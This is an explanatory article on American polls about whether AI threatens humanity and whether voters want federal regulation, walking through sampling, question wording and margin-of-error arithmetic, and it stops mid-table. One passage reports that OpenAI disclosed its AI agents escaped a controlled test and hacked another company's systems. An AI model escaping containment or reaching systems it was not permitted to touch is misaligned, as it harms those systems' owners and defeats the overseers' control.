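# Voters who see AI as a threat to humanity, and their support for federal regulation

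## What polls can show about fear of AI and support for regulation

American pollsters have been asking whether artificial intelligence (AI) endangers humanity since at least April 2023, when YouGov asked 20,810 adults. A month later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced that the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many more polls have followed, and advocacy groups now cite them as evidence that voters want government to restrain the industry.

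A person can believe that AI threatens humanity, want rules for it, or vote on the issue without doing the other two. Someone may expect AI to cause a disaster and still oppose regulation because they distrust Congress. A parent may want strict rules for children's chatbots and never think about extinction. Either of them may vote based on the cost of living rather than AI.

### Threat to humanity and job loss

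Seeing AI as a *threat to humanity* means believing that it could cause human extinction, end civilisation or escape human control. People with this fear often have loss of control in mind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Other people worry more about catastrophic misuse, such as a group using AI to make a biological weapon. The worst outcome in either case is extinction. Some experts find extinction through loss of control plausible, while others argue that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

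Mass job loss is a different kind of harm because humanity would survive it. Governments might respond with retraining or income support, which would do nothing about an AI system that nobody can switch off. Bengio and colleagues report that economists also disagree, with some expecting new jobs to offset the losses and others expecting automation to cut employment and wages significantly.

A person can hold both fears. In October 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many wanted it to prioritise protecting workers. If 80% gave each answer, at least 60% must have given both. People can call a government task important without fearing what happens if the government fails at it,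 but the overlap is too large for these to be two separate groups.

### Whom the pollsters interview

Polls on AI sample three populations. *Adults* are all residents aged 18 or over, *registered voters* are those on the electoral roll, and *likely voters* are those a pollster expects to vote. The last group is an estimate. Pollsters commonly identify likely voters by asking people whether they will vote or by checking records for those who voted in several past elections, according to the organisation Public Wise. But people predict their own behaviour badly and feel some pressure to say they will vote, as Pew Research Center explains in *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024). Roughly a third of eligible Americans do not vote even in presidential elections.

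Poll results can depend on who is surveyed. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) surveyed 2,840 registered voters and checked their turnout against voter files. Among those who had voted in the 2024 general election, 59% wanted the government to regulate AI significantly, compared with 50% of those who had not. Among primary voters, the figure was 71%. A poll of all adults may therefore understate support for regulation among the people who elect legislators.

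Poll results also depend on how the pollster finds respondents. For a *random sample*, the pollster draws people by chance from a list that covers nearly everyone. Most random-sample panels in the United States now recruit by drawing home addresses or telephone numbers, according to Pew Research Center's *Assessing the accuracy of estimates for U.S. adults* (2023). For an *opt-in sample*, people volunteer, often through an advertisement or a website that pays for completed surveys. Pollsters then correct either kind of sample by *weighting* the answers. For example, if graduates make up too much of the sample, each graduate's answers count for less and everyone else's for more.

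Weighting cannot fix every problem with opt-in surveys. Pew Research Center puts their average error at up to twice that of surveys with random samples. Fraud has also become a concern. The pollster Gary Langer collected the evidence in a conference talk, *Opt-in Online Research* (2026), including a study of several online panels that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases, and in 41% at one panel. These problems don't justify discarding every opt-in poll on AI, since such polls make up much of the record. A 40-point gap in an opt-in poll probably reflects a real difference, but a four-point gap may not.

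The *margin of error* measures the uncertainty that comes from interviewing some people instead of everyone. For a random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is widest when *p* is one half. With 1,000 respondents, the widest margin is about ±3 percentage points. In an example from the American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), 58% of such a sample approve of a governor, so the true figure probably lies between 55% and 61%. For a subgroup of 200 within that sample, the margin grows to ±6.9 points.

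The margin-of-error formula does not account for errors that arise when people misunderstand questions or refuse to take part, and Pew Research Center estimates that the real error is often about double the published margin. The formula also does not cover opt-in samples. Some pollsters publish a margin for those samples anyway, but it depends on modelling assumptions about what repeated samples would look like, as Pew Research Center's *Variability of survey estimates* (2018) explains.

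### Five kinds of question

A *concern question* measures how worried a person is about one named danger. An invented example is "How concerned are you that AI could wipe out humanity?" The answers are hard to interpret, because "very concerned" can mean that the person thinks the outcome is likely or only that it would be terrible. People can also say they are concerned about any number of dangers, without choosing between them. In a second poll in April 2023, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, but 66% said the same of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion. One in ten were concerned about all nine dangers on the list. Earlier in the questionnaire, before naming any cause, YouGov had asked about human extinction in general, and only 43% were concerned. Mentioning a specific danger seems to make people more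 willing to say that they worry about it.

A *likelihood question* measures how probable a person thinks an outcome is, such as "How likely is it that AI will wipe out humanity in the next hundred years?" The share of people who call extinction likely is not necessarily smaller than the share who are concerned about it. In the same YouGov poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, almost the same share as were concerned. For an act of God, more people called it likely (62%) than were concerned (42%). Results depend a good deal on the answer options, since "somewhat likely" can mean anything from a faint possibility to an even chance.

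With a *forced-choice question* the respondent has to pick one option from several: "Which worries you more, AI taking jobs or AI escaping human control?" Someone terrified of both and someone barely bothered by either can give the same answer, so the result ranks the fears without measuring them. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a concern question and a forced choice side by side. Of the adults surveyed, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. It would be a mistake to read the 33% as the share who fear autonomous AI. (Confusingly, Pew Research Center uses "forced-choice" for a different format, in which respondents answer yes or no to every item on a list.)

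In a *combined question*, each answer option joins two opinions. Suppose the choices are "AI is dangerous and the government should regulate it" and "AI is useful and the government should leave it alone". Neither option fits someone who finds AI useful and wants it regulated. Survey researchers call such questions double-barrelled, and Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises against them because the answers are difficult to interpret. The Center Square's April 2025 poll combined a belief about AI with a policy in this way.

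An *issue-priority question*, such as "Which one issue will matter most to your vote?", shows how high a voter ranks AI among other issues. Political scientists call this ranking salience, and *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) connects it to how much an issue counts when governments make policy. Answers depend heavily on the question's format. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew Research Center found that 58% of voters chose the economy as their most important issue when given a list of five, but only 35% named it when answering in their own words. The list format most understates the importance of issues left off it. Format can also affect answers about extinction. *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), by Rethink Priorities, estimated that only 9% of British adults would mention AI if asked, without prompting, for the three likeliest causes of human extinction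 within a century. The contrast with YouGov's 46% in the United States is only suggestive because the countries differ, but few people seem to think of AI unprompted.

### One hundred people, three headlines

Suppose a pollster asks the same 100 people a concern question, a likelihood question and an issue-priority question. All the numbers here are invented.

| Group | People | Concerned about extinction | Think extinction likely | Name AI as top issue |
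|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not concerned | 30 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Concerned, but think it unlikely | 45 | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| Concerned, and think it likely | 25 | 25 | 25 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 25 | 5 |

Suppose that of 100 voters, 70 are concerned about extinction from AI, 25 of those 70 expect it, and 5 name AI as their top issue, including one who isn't concerned about extinction. Three newspapers could each report a different one of these figures, and all would be right. The 45 who are concerned but don't expect extinction might put the odds at one in fifty, which is low but still too high for comfort when everyone's life is at stake. Most of the 25 who expect extinction name some other issue, perhaps because extinction seems distant or because they see no candidate who would do anything about it. The 5 who put AI first are not simply the most frightened of the 70, since the unconcerned voter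 among them might be a translator who has lost her clients to AI.

In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their top two issues.

### From a fear to a policy demand

A poll question's *topline* is its result for the whole sample. If the toplines are 70% concerned and 70% in favor of regulation, at least 40% must hold both views, but the two views could be strongly linked, unrelated, or even negatively linked.

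A *crosstab* is a table that compares the answers of different groups. To find out whether people who fear AI are more likely to support regulating it, a pollster has to ask about the fear and the policy separately, then group respondents by their answers about the fear. The questionnaire behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) allows this kind of comparison, although it asked about risk to society, a much broader idea than a threat to humanity. Respondents rated AI on a seven-point scale from opportunity to risk for human society, and on another scale rated how far they agreed that it requires regulation. Pollsters more often publish breakdowns by demographic group. The tables in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a random-sample survey of 1,320 adults, split the answers by party, AI use and age. These tables show whether one party worries more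 than the other, but not whether worried people want more rules.

Suppose that in the invented example, 56 of the 70 concerned people want regulation, as do 15 of the other 30. Support is then 80% among the concerned and 50% among the rest, but this association does not show that fear caused the support. Distrust of technology companies might lead people to both opinions, and people who already favour regulation might find alarming predictions easier to believe. Results for small groups are also imprecise. In a random sample of 1,000, the 5% who put AI first are 50 people, which gives a margin of error of about ±14 points. In opt-in samples, associations between answers sometimes differ from those in random samples, according to research that Langer cites.

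An *experiment* can establish cause. The pollster randomly assigns respondents to different versions of the questionnaire, so that the groups differ only in what they read. If half read a paragraph about extinction and then support regulation more than the other half, the paragraph caused the difference. But this shows only the immediate effect of one paragraph, and a belief that someone has held for years may affect their support differently.

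YouGov ran a small experiment on question wording in its second April 2023 poll, which asked about support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% with a bare question, 61% with a version that cited technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% with one that also gave the critics' case. With roughly 330 people per version, these differences could be due to chance. The version citing the leaders' fears had drawn 69% support earlier that month, but the news, the question order and the population sampled all changed between the two polls, and none of these changes was randomly assigned.

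### Regulation by whom

Support for regulation in general is also limited evidence of support for *federal regulation*, meaning binding rules set by Congress or a national agency. A person who tells a pollster that AI "requires regulation" might be content with state laws, or even be thinking of companies' voluntary commitments. In the Verasight survey, 57% of registered voters wanted the government to regulate AI significantly. When the firm asked who should be primarily responsible for AI safety, 28% chose the government, 43% the companies and 26% an independent body. These answers can be consistent, since a voter may expect companies to make their products safe and the government to punish them if they do not, but the 57% figure does not measure how many voters want a new federal agency.

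Some voters want AI regulated but would rather the federal government did not do it. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a May 2025 survey in which 53% of likely voters trusted state and local leaders more than politicians in Congress to regulate AI appropriately. Voters who prefer state regulation may well oppose *preemption*, a federal law that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. The memo also cites a November 2025 poll in which 57% opposed and 19% supported an attempt in Congress to block state AI rules through a defence bill.

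## The Center Square poll of April 2025: threat, job loss and regulation in one question

In April 2025, the polling firm Noble Predictive Insights asked American registered voters a single question about AI that covered the threat to humanity, job loss and federal regulation. Of these voters, 33% chose an answer describing AI as a threat to humanity, and 31% chose one describing heavy job losses but no such threat. Both answers also included the statement that the federal government must regulate the AI industry, so the poll's sponsor could add them and report 64% support for regulation. That total is fairly solid, but the split between the two fears is much harder to interpret, and the poll can't show whether people who fear for humanity want regulation more than others do.

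### The sponsor, the sample and the answers

The Center Square, a news service, sponsored the poll. It pays for the Voters' Voice Poll, a recurring national survey, and writes news stories about the results. The service is run by the Franklin News Foundation, a conservative nonprofit that favours free markets and limited government. An organisation with those views has no obvious reason to want a poll to find majority support for regulation.

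According to The Center Square's *Most Americans want government to regulate artificial intelligence*, Noble surveyed 2,527 registered voters from April 15 to 18. It recruited them through an opt-in online panel and text messages inviting people to answer online. The sample had 1,089 Republicans, 1,187 Democrats and 251 "True Independents", who said they leaned towards neither party. Noble weighted each group separately by age, region, gender, education and race. The story doesn't break down the answers by party, and it describes the answer options without printing the question.

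The sponsor has also promoted the series as one of the largest polls of likely voters, although Noble samples registered voters. The difference probably matters little here, because 2,295 of the 2,535 respondents in the July 2024 round qualified as likely voters, and the two groups' answers to the AI questions were within about two points of each other.

The options in April 2025, with short labels added, were as follows.

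| Label | Belief about AI | Policy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Poses a threat to humanity | Federal government must regulate the industry | 33% |
| Jobs | Will eliminate many jobs, but isn't a threat to humanity | Federal government must regulate the industry | 31% |
| Aid | None stated | No regulation, but government help for people who lose jobs to AI | 13% |
| Status quo | None stated | No regulation, and existing unemployment programmes are enough | 7% |
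| Not sure | None stated | None stated | 14% |

These shares add up to 98%. Rounding is unlikely to explain the missing two points, because nearly all five figures would have to have been rounded down by close to half a point. A few respondents may have skipped the question or given an answer that the story left out.

Noble also asked people how worried they were about losing their own job to AI. The Center Square reported that about 40% were worried, but its detailed figures add up to 38%, with 14% "very worried" and 24% "somewhat worried". Another 21% were not very worried, 30% were not at all worried and 8% were unsure. People can worry about their own job without expecting AI to eliminate many jobs, and the reverse is also possible. A retired accountant, for example, might expect widespread job losses but have no job to worry about.

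While 38% of voters were worried about their own job, only 31% chose the jobs answer, so at least 7% were worried but did not choose it. Some of them may have chosen the aid answer, which also concerns people who lose work. Others may have feared for humanity as well as for their own job, so the jobs answer did not fit their view because it ruled out a threat to humanity.

### How 33% and 31% became 64%

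The shares for the threat and jobs answers can be added because both answers made the same call for regulation and nobody could choose both. Together they total 64%, compared with 20% for answers that rejected regulation. That 44-point lead is probably too large for sampling error or the opt-in sample to explain.

The Center Square combined two answers again in March 2026, with less justification. In *Many voters blame AI data centers for rising electricity costs* (2026), it reported that 37% of registered voters blamed data centres for higher bills. Only 15% blamed the data centres themselves. The other 22% said companies were using data centres as an excuse to raise profits, which sounds more like blaming the companies.

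The 64% figure describes registered voters, but the story's headline refers to "Americans". Public Citizen made the same substitution in its 2026 memo, under the heading "Two Thirds of Americans Want AI Regulation". It also left out the split between threat and jobs, so the memo doesn't show that about half of the 64% came from voters who chose an answer denying that AI threatens humanity.

The question also didn't offer regulation by the states. A voter who wanted Colorado or California to write the rules had to choose federal regulation, no regulation or "not sure". Some of the 64% may therefore prefer state rules to federal ones, and some of the 20% may oppose only federal regulation.

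David Byler, Noble's head of research, thought the majority favoured regulation because most people would lose little from it. Few people work in AI, he told The Center Square, so anyone who is at all worried sees "only benefits to restricting AI". This is plausible, but the poll did not test it, since neither of the answers favouring regulation mentioned a drawback, such as slower medical research or falling behind China. If Byler is right, support should drop when a question mentions drawbacks like these.

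### Whether the two-point gap is real

More voters chose the threat answer than the jobs answer, by 33% to 31%. To judge whether chance could produce that gap, give each respondent a score of +1 for the threat answer, −1 for the jobs answer and 0 for anything else. The average score is then the gap between the two shares, *p*₁ − *p*₂. The average of the squared scores is *p*₁ + *p*₂, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, so in a random sample of *n* people the standard error of the gap is:

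√[(*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*]

For this poll, that gives √[(0.33 + 0.31 − 0.02²)/2,527] = 0.0159, or about 1.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±3.1 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from a 1.1-point lead for the jobs answer to a 5.1-point lead for the threat answer. If the two answers were equally popular among all registered voters, about one random sample in five would still show a gap of two points or more in either direction.

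The gap is therefore not statistically significant. Rounding does not change this, since unrounded shares of almost 33.5% and just over 30.5% would still be less than 3.1 points apart. With these percentages, Noble would have needed about 6,100 respondents for a two-point gap to be significant.

Each respondent gave one answer, so a voter who switches from jobs to threat lowers the jobs share and raises the threat share, which moves the gap twice as far as it moves either share. An easy mistake in this test is to treat the two shares as if they came from separate samples, and this makes the standard error too small, at 1.3 points.

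Even the correct formula understates the poll's margin of error, because it assumes a simple random sample. Weighting usually makes estimates less precise, and pollsters report this loss as a *design effect*, the factor by which the variance grows. Noble seems to leave this out of its published margins. For its June 2026 round of 2,585 people, it reported ±1.93 points, which is exactly what the formula for an unweighted random sample gives. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported a design effect of 1.68 for its 2026 survey on AI. If Noble's were the same, the margin on the gap would widen from ±3.1 to ±4.0 points. Neither figure accounts for the bias that can come from recruiting volunteers.

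So the poll gives no good reason to think the threat answer was more popular than the jobs answer. The two may not have been equally popular, though, since a true lead of four or five points for the threat answer would also fit the data.

### Opinions with no matching answer

The answer choices are a bigger problem than sampling error. The poll offered no separate choice for several common combinations of opinions, so a larger sample would measure more precisely how many people choose each answer but would still not show what they believe.

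Someone who feared both extinction and job loss, and wanted federal rules, had to choose the threat answer. The jobs answer was for people who expected AI to eliminate many jobs, denied that it threatens humanity and wanted federal regulation. The 31% who chose it held those views or found them closest to their own, so they are only some of the people who expect AI to eliminate many jobs. If most of the 33% who chose the threat answer also expected heavy job losses, job loss could be by far the more common fear.

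The question also offered no answer for people who wanted regulation for other reasons. A parent worried about chatbots and children, or a voter worried about faked videos of candidates, might expect neither extinction nor mass unemployment, but could support federal regulation only by endorsing one of those predictions. This could have inflated the share choosing either answer, and there is no way to tell by how much.

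The most important omission for studying the link between fear and policy is an answer saying that AI is a threat to humanity but the government should not regulate it. A voter might hold that view because they think regulators would be incompetent, or because they fear that China would build the dangerous systems first. Without that option, everyone recorded as seeing a threat also supports regulation. This 100% agreement results from how Noble wrote the options, so it is not evidence of how voters' views on the two are related.

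A comparison that looks more informative uses the three answers other than "threat" and "not sure". Jobs, aid and status quo together drew 51% of voters, and 31 of those 51 points, or 61%, went to the answer that included federal regulation. The 39-point gap between this figure and the 100% among people who chose the threat answer does not measure how much fear for humanity adds to support, because the 100% was guaranteed in advance. The 61% is also shaky because it leaves out the 14% who were not sure. If they count as people who did not choose the threat answer, the share wanting regulation falls to 48%.

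The aid and status quo answers, as The Center Square described them, took no position on whether AI threatens humanity, so some of the 20% who chose them may well have believed that it does. Two invented electorates of 100 voters, both of which would produce the published result, show the effect of this.

| | Electorate A | Electorate B |
|---|---|---|
| See a threat, want federal regulation | 33 | 33 |
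| See a threat, oppose regulation | 0 | 20 |
| See no threat, want federal regulation | 31 | 31 |
| See no threat, oppose regulation | 20 | 0 |
| Not sure, or missing from the published figures | 16 | 16 |
| Support for regulation among those who see a threat | 100% | 62% |
| Support for regulation among those who see no threat | 61% | 100% |

People who see a threat are much more likely than others to want regulation in electorate A, and much less likely in electorate B. Both cases are extreme, and B is hard to believe because it requires every opponent of regulation to think that AI threatens humanity. But B is still consistent with the poll, so determining even the direction of the relationship requires other evidence.

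The responses suggest that voters can want federal regulation without fearing for humanity. Nearly a third of the sample chose an answer that combined federal rules with an explicit denial of the threat. Some of them may have been choosing the least bad option, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them feared extinction, because the threat answer offered the same policy without the denial.

### Later rounds of the poll

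In the 2026 rounds, Noble asked about jobs and regulation in separate questions. The Center Square's coverage of those rounds contains no new figures for the combined question, so we can't tell from it whether the split between threat and jobs has changed since April 2025.

For the June 2026 round, Noble surveyed 2,585 registered voters and asked whether there was too much or too little government regulation of AI. The Center Square (2026) reported that 45% said "too little", 23% "about the right amount" and 13% "too much", while 18% were not sure. The 45% is not directly comparable with the 64% who said in 2025 that the federal government must regulate AI, because the questions differed. Voters could give the 2025 answer without judging how much regulation already existed, so a voter who still held that view in 2026 but was satisfied with the current rules would have answered "about the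 right amount". The 2026 question also referred to government in general, so it covered state as well as federal rules.

The June results include the party breakdown missing from the 2025 story. Among Democrats, 53% said there was too little regulation, compared with 41% of True Independents and 37% of Republicans. The 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is about seven times its standard error under simple random sampling, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The age gap was similar, with 55% of those over 65 wanting more regulation and 37% of those aged 18 to 29. Applying these party figures to the 2025 question would be risky because the two polls appear to have grouped voters differently. The June groups of Republicans, Democrats and True Independents add up to 2,225 people, 360 short of the full sample. The rest are probably independents who lean towards a party, whom Noble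 appears to have counted as Republicans or Democrats in 2025.

In June 2026, 36% of voters were very concerned and 34% somewhat concerned about AI replacing jobs, according to The Center Square. A year earlier, 38% were worried about their own job. Some of that increase may be real, but the question seems to have changed. In its 2026 story, The Center Square at one point describes the concern as being about people's own jobs "or those of others in the community", which would explain why 72% of people aged 65 and over, many of them retired, shared it. Among those aged 18 to 29, the figure was 66%.

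Much of the 2026 polling concerned data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems. The Center Square reported that in June, 62% of voters said local governments should be cautious about approving new data centres because of the strain on electricity, water and land, while 24% wanted local governments to encourage them for the jobs and tax revenue. This question also combined issues, since each answer included both a policy and a reason for it. In August, Noble surveyed 2,533 voters, and 68% thought communities should be able to limit data centres that strained local resources.

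In the August round, voters were also asked who should have the most say over whether a data centre is approved. Styf reported in *Voters want local governments to have most say on data center projects* (2026) that 50% chose local government, 21% state government and 11% the federal government. This is compatible with the 64% of April 2025, because local governments in the United States normally decide what gets built where, and a voter can want the county to make that decision while Congress regulates what the computers inside may do. Still, a general finding about "AI regulation" shouldn't be applied to every AI issue.

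### What separate questions find

The same poll series used separate questions for the two fears in July 2024, nine months before the combined question. *U.S. Voters Suspect AI Could Impact Their Lives as It Develops* (Pauley, 2024) reported that 64% to 65% of respondents agreed that careless or inappropriate use of AI could threaten "the survival of the human race". About 36% agreed that they were worried AI would take their job, and 55% disagreed.

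The share who saw a threat in July 2024 was nearly twice the 33% who chose the threat answer in April 2025. The wording is a likelier explanation than a decline in fear. In 2024, respondents only had to agree that AI *could* threaten survival if people used it badly, and someone who considers AI safe in competent hands can agree with that. They could also agree without giving up another answer. By contrast, the share worried about their own job was similar in both years, at 36% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, and Noble asked about that fear by itself both times.

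A nationally representative poll that a team of political scientists conducted in April 2025, the same month as the combined question, gives a closer comparison. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, published by ExpertFile and the Cobb County Courier, reports that 56% of Americans worried that AI would threaten the future of humanity, including 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. On a separate question, 58% agreed that the government should strictly regulate AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked about regulation by itself that month, and 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, according to Public Citizen.

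These polls sampled Americans rather than registered voters, and their wording differed from Noble's. Their figures for regulation are still fairly close to Noble's 64%, but the 56% who saw a threat is far above Noble's 33%. This is roughly what one would expect if the combined question measured support for regulation fairly well but missed many people who see a threat. Some of those people may have chosen the jobs answer because unemployment seemed more pressing, even though choosing it meant denying that AI threatens humanity.

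Another possibility is that many people see a threat but consider it modest. When Emerson College Polling asked Pennsylvanians to rate the threat AI poses to humanity, 30% called it significant, 41% moderate and 20% minor, while 10% saw none. A voter who considers the threat minor might have picked either of the answers favouring regulation in Noble's poll. The 33% who chose the threat answer could be mostly people with a strong fear of AI, though one state's results can't establish that for the whole country.

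Separate questions, like those the Reuters/Ipsos and AP-NORC polls later asked about jobs and human control, would have let Noble count people who feared extinction, job loss or both. But the overall percentages for each question would not have shown how fear relates to views on policy. In the political scientists' poll, for example, the overall percentages are consistent with anywhere from 25% to 100% of worried respondents supporting strict regulation.

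## The September 2026 polls on whether AI could end humanity

In September 2026, several people who build AI warned publicly that it might kill everyone. A researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the essay. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reported that another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within ten years above 10%. OpenAI had also disclosed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped a controlled test over the summer and hacked into another company's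 systems. But on September 14, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (Associated Press, 2026).

In September 2026, Politico's poll found that 63% of adults saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and Quinnipiac's found 73% concerned about human survival. YouGov has asked one question in nearly the same words since 2023, and its results were about the same in April 2026 as three years earlier, so the high September figures don't necessarily mean that fear has surged. Most of the gap between the polls probably comes from question wording.

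### How many people saw a risk

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, so Trump made his remark midway through the survey. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. These total 63%, the figure in the headline of Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Other press accounts rounded this up to "about two-thirds".

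Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, Landymore reported. The remaining 15% of the sample may have chosen an answer in between, such as a small risk, or may have said they didn't know. The share who saw more than a very small risk could therefore be anywhere from 63% to 78%.

The 17% figure for "almost certain" is also hard to interpret. Some respondents may have picked the strongest answer to show how alarmed they were, without believing the odds were above 90%. The weaker answers are vague too, since someone who agreed with Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% could reasonably call that risk either moderate or significant. For comparison, about a quarter of registered voters called extinction likely in The Argument's June 2026 poll.

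In Quinnipiac's poll, published on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). Another 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% were not concerned at all.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported on September 18 that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. This worry is much broader than a fear of extinction. For example, an AI system that shut down a hospital's computers would harm people without threatening humanity. The result therefore shows that many people fear losing control of AI, but not how bad they expect the consequences to be.

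### Misuse by people and AI acting alone

When Quinnipiac made people choose between misuse by humans and autonomous AI agents, 52% chose misuse and 33% chose autonomous agents. Twelve percent had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm to humanity. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm". The poll supports only the narrower claim that more people rank misuse first. The CBS result suggests that many of the 52% would also say they feared AI acting alone if asked about it separately.

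Respondents who chose misuse might also fear extinction, since misuse could include making a biological weapon. So the 33% may not be the only respondents who see AI as a threat to humanity.

Quinnipiac also found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none at all. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Landymore's conclusion that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying" goes too far, because a person can think Amodei is sincere but wrong. The two polls are compatible, because believing that a company's leaders are building something they think could kill you is a good reason not to trust them.

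### Slowing down, pausing and losing the lead

Support for halting AI development depended heavily on the alternatives offered. Politico asked respondents to choose between two statements. Forty-eight percent chose the one saying that AI is "good enough" and companies should pause development to reduce the risks, while 31% chose the one saying that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Like The Center Square's April 2025 question, Politico's tied each policy to a reason, so neither statement quite fitted someone who thought AI was still mediocre but wanted a pause because it was dangerous.

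When Quinnipiac gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety could be evaluated. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Politico's poll didn't offer a slowdown, so many of the 48% who chose a pause might have preferred to slow down instead.

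At the other extreme, more than two thirds of likely voters backed a pause in a Data for Progress poll published in early September. Common Dreams reported that the firm asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI development until guardrails were in place and to ban superintelligent AI. Voters who agree with a single proposal may not have weighed it against a milder one. A headline could cite one of these polls to say that 30%, 48% or two thirds of the public want to stop.

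Amodei was asking for cooperation between companies, so somebody could have chosen "slow down" in Quinnipiac's poll while opposing new laws. Two of Quinnipiac's other questions are more closely related to regulation. In the first, 91% of adults said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who said it was very important. But "guardrails" is a vague and appealing word that could include voluntary commitments.

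The second question is more informative because it concerned binding rules, and 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Only 9% were opposed. At least 59% of adults must have both supported the requirement and been concerned about human survival. But Quinnipiac's release doesn't indicate that the question specified who would write or enforce the standards, so supporters might have had in mind Congress, a state government or an independent body whose standards the law would recognise.

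David Byler of Noble Predictive Insights has suggested that people favour restricting AI because they see no downside for themselves. 86% still supported safety standards when one possible downside, slower AI development, was named, but many people may consider that a benefit.

Falling behind other countries is a more obvious drawback. In Politico's poll, a slim plurality of adults were willing to accept losing the US lead in AI (43% to 37%). Quinnipiac's respondents seemed far less divided. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported that 81% considered safety more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation, while 14% put innovation first. The results probably differ because people can rank safety above innovation while hoping to keep both, and Politico's question ruled that out by asking them to accept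 losing the lead. This gives Byler's explanation some support, though the polls differed in too many ways to measure how much mentioning a drawback matters.

### Parties and voters

In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, as did 60% of Trump voters. The two groups were equally likely to call that outcome almost certain. Trump called the danger a hoax that same week.

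The groups disagreed more about what to do. Harris voters favoured a pause over continued development by 58% to 28%, while Trump voters were almost evenly split, at 44% to 40%. One possible reason is that Trump voters who see the risk are more worried about China building the same systems first, but the published figures don't show whether this is true.

The Economist/YouGov poll of September 18 to 21 found a wider gap. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called AI risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. The two polls measured different things, so the lower Republican figure doesn't show that Trump's remark had calmed Republicans in the few days since Politico's poll. "AI risks" can cover job losses, electricity bills and faked videos as well as extinction, and YouGov's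 figures here include only people who chose "very serious". A Republican who saw a moderate risk to humanity might well not choose that answer, and would count among the 60% in Politico's poll but not among the 29% in YouGov's.

Politico and Quinnipiac both surveyed adults, many of whom don't vote. In Politico's poll, 79% of all adults chose one of the two statements about a pause, compared with 86% of Harris voters and 84% of Trump voters, so the rest of the sample must have been less likely to choose one. Both a pause and continued development probably have somewhat more support among voters than among all adults.

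Fear of extinction could be less common among voters than among adults in general, because older people vote more and may fear it less. In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, but only 30% of those aged 65 and over. Older people were more likely to want strict regulation when YouGov (2026) surveyed adult citizens from March 31 to April 2, 2026. Of those aged 65 and over, 57% wanted AI to be "much more regulated", compared with 46% of those under 30. The age pattern in fear may have changed between the two surveys. If it hasn't, the age group that fears extinction least most wants strict rules, and must have other reasons for wanting them.

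### Why the shares run from 45% to 73%

The table compares three 2026 polls that asked about the survival of humanity.

| Poll | What it asked about | Strongest answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 31 to April 2 | AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth" | 18% very concerned | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
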